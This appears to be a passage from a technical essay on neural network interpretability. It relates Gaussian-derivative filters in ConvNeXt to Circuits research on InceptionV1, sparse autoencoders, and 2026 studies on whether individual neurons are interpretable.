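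If this reading is right, the filter should respond strongly and positively to vertical edges in new images that are brighter on the right, whatever object they belong to. If the images were uncorrelated noise, the correlation between predicted and actual responses would equal the correlation between the idealised and learned filters, which is above 0.9 for most of the directional master key filters. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are correlated, so the value there could be higher or lower.

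### The same filter in a deeper layer

ConvNeXt's first layer turns each 4×4 block of pixels into 96 learned channels, and the depthwise filters, including Filter 5, work on those channels rather than on the photograph. We can still use the same arithmetic to predict where a channel's values rise or fall, but not what those values represent.

Imagine one channel that equals 1 on fur and 0 elsewhere, and another that equals 1 on grass and 0 elsewhere. Filter 5 acts on both. One unit in the next pointwise layer subtracts the grass response from the fur response, and a second unit adds them:

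| Scene, from left to right | Fur response | Grass response | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, then fur | 0.31 | −0.31 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Sky, then fur | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Sky, then grass | 0 | 0.31 | −0.31 | 0.31 |

The two units use the same two filters and differ only in the sign of one pointwise weight. The first unit responds most strongly where grass meets fur. The second responds where either material meets the sky but does not respond to the boundary between grass and fur.

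A real ConvNeXt block mixes channels much more thoroughly. After the depthwise filter, it normalises the channels at each position, combines them into more channels, applies a nonlinearity, scales each channel by its strength relative to the others, and combines them again. It then adds the block's input. An output channel can therefore contain the unfiltered input as well as many filtered channels, so "first derivative" describes only one part of the result.

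We can still infer from a filter's shape how it responds to its input channel. A centred derivative gives zero wherever the channel is flat, whatever the channel represents. If we know from other evidence that a channel marks fur, we can use the basis to predict that its horizontal derivative will mark the left and right borders of the fur, with opposite signs. We cannot use the basis to establish that the channel marks fur.

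ConvNeXtV2 Tiny uses only a few filter shapes at every depth, so a filter's shape alone can tell us little about the feature it computes. Each depthwise layer in the last stage has 768 channels. If there are only eight shapes, at least one of them must occur in 96 or more of those channels. Naming one of eight shapes takes three bits, so a list of the shapes of all 6,624 depthwise filters would fit into about 2.5 kilobytes, while the network's 28 million weights take up 112 megabytes at the usual 32 bits each.

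Frozen filters work well in networks trained on other kinds of object, which also suggests that the filters contain hardly any information about particular objects. The eight shapes are attractive as a basis because they are so general, but for the same reason we can infer little from them about what any one feature means.

The filters' derivative types could still be useful clues in combination with others. To test this, researchers could describe a set of deep units using the images that activate their input channels, then write a second set of descriptions that adds the filter types. If the second set better predicted the units' responses to new photographs, and randomly assigned types gave no such improvement, the derivative types would be helping to interpret deep features.

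### Circuits in InceptionV1

The Circuits project, which began publishing in 2020, instead interpreted features by examining individual neurons and the weights between them in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In a catalogue published that year, its researchers sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families by hand, based on the images that activated them, artificial images designed to activate them, and their connections. Many families contain the same feature at different orientations.

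The catalogue describes the first layer mainly as Gabor filters and colour contrast detectors. In the second layer, some neurons combine Gabor filters of opposite sign and so respond to an edge whichever side is darker. Gaussian derivatives could describe this step just as well. Adding the positive part of L_x to the positive part of −L_x gives |L_x|, the strength of a vertical edge regardless of its sign.

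In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network's features track properties that people can put into words. They chose curve detectors, neurons slightly further from the input that they call "a modest step" from edge-detecting Gabor filters. Artificial curves are also easy to generate, so researchers can vary a curve's orientation and radius and measure how a neuron responds.

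The jet can express this property too. The curvature of the line of equal brightness through a point is

κ = −(L_y² L_xx − 2 L_x L_y L_xy + L_x² L_yy) / (L_x² + L_y²)^(3/2)

For the round image −(x² + y²)/2, at a point 5 pixels to the right of the centre, L_x is −5, L_y and L_xy are 0, and L_xx and L_yy are both −1. The formula gives 25/125 = 0.2, the curvature of a circle with radius 5. The formula defines curvature, but it requires multiplying and dividing derivatives, whereas a convolutional layer adds weighted inputs and then applies a simple nonlinearity. InceptionV1 instead detects curves by combining short edge segments arranged along an arc.

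Other early features are less like derivatives of brightness. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. Suppose pixels on the left alternate between 0 and 20, and pixels on the right are all 10. The average brightness is the same on both sides, so a first derivative at a coarse scale hardly responds. If the network first measures the absolute difference between neighbouring pixels, it gets 20 on the left and 0 on the right, and a derivative of that map finds the boundary. We can thus describe such a detector with derivatives, as a two-step computation, but the filter in the second step would not show that its input was a map of fine detail.

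### What sparse autoencoders added

Some neurons in the catalogue resisted description because they responded to apparently unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons for each feature. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for these combinations with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations x as

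x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here b is a constant vector, each d_i is a learned direction, and only a few of the strengths f_i are large for any one input. The method is related to the sparse coding that Olshausen and Field applied to photographs, but it decomposes activations instead of pixels.

Gorton found features that fill several of the gaps between the orientations of the known curve detectors, then checked them with artificial curves. Objects can appear at any angle, so by symmetry we would expect any detector to have rotated copies covering a complete set of orientations. The discovery therefore does not favour Gaussian derivatives over other filters.

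The 2020 catalogue could not classify neuron 44 in the second layer. The autoencoder split it into brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and more complex Gabor features. A brightness gradient is a first derivative of a blurred image, so a Gaussian derivative could describe its direction and scale. But Gorton identified these features from images, without fitting any derivatives.

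Another neuron responded to boundaries, and more strongly when one side was fur. The autoencoder appeared to separate it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. This is a real case like the fur and grass example, because orientation alone would not distinguish the two features. The separation also depends on the method's settings. A neuron that responded to two different curves split into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature, which weakened when Gorton increased the penalty on activity.

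InceptionV1 also runs filters of different sizes in parallel branches. Experiments found many features spread across these branches, although Gorton had first assumed that each feature would stay in the branch with the most suitable filter size. In one layer, even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80 per cent of its representation there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of features spread across layers. A feature spread across branches or layers has no single filter whose shape we could interpret.

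### The return to individual neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the original Circuits work, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the search for hidden combinations had been largely unnecessary. Cammarata attributed InceptionV1's confusing neurons to architectural problems and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons represented broader categories, such as cars instead of particular kinds of car.

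One famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which had seemed to be a clear case of unrelated meanings. According to an MIT Technology Review article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. The V is a shape in the image, and the network assembles it over many layers. Gaussian derivatives could describe the edges that form the V, but no single derivative describes the V itself.

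In the same article, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings is understood. Both were objecting to the broader claims about language models, which later studies have tested in more detail.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in a Qwen language model. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than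 anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A theory of meaning should make predictions of this kind, but these came from experiments on the neurons' behaviour.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic focused on what a neuron contributes to the output rather than what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model raises the probability of "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

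Researchers still disagree about how far these results simplify a whole network. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An explanation of a single prediction may therefore be longer in a larger model, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

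None of this evidence depends on Gaussian derivatives. Each neuron in the language model studies acts at one position in the text, so it has no spatial filter. The closest counterparts in ConvNeXt are the units of the pointwise layers, which mix channels at one position in the image. If methods for describing neurons also work on these units, researchers could use them to identify what a channel represents, then use the derivative labels to describe how the next block compares that content across space.
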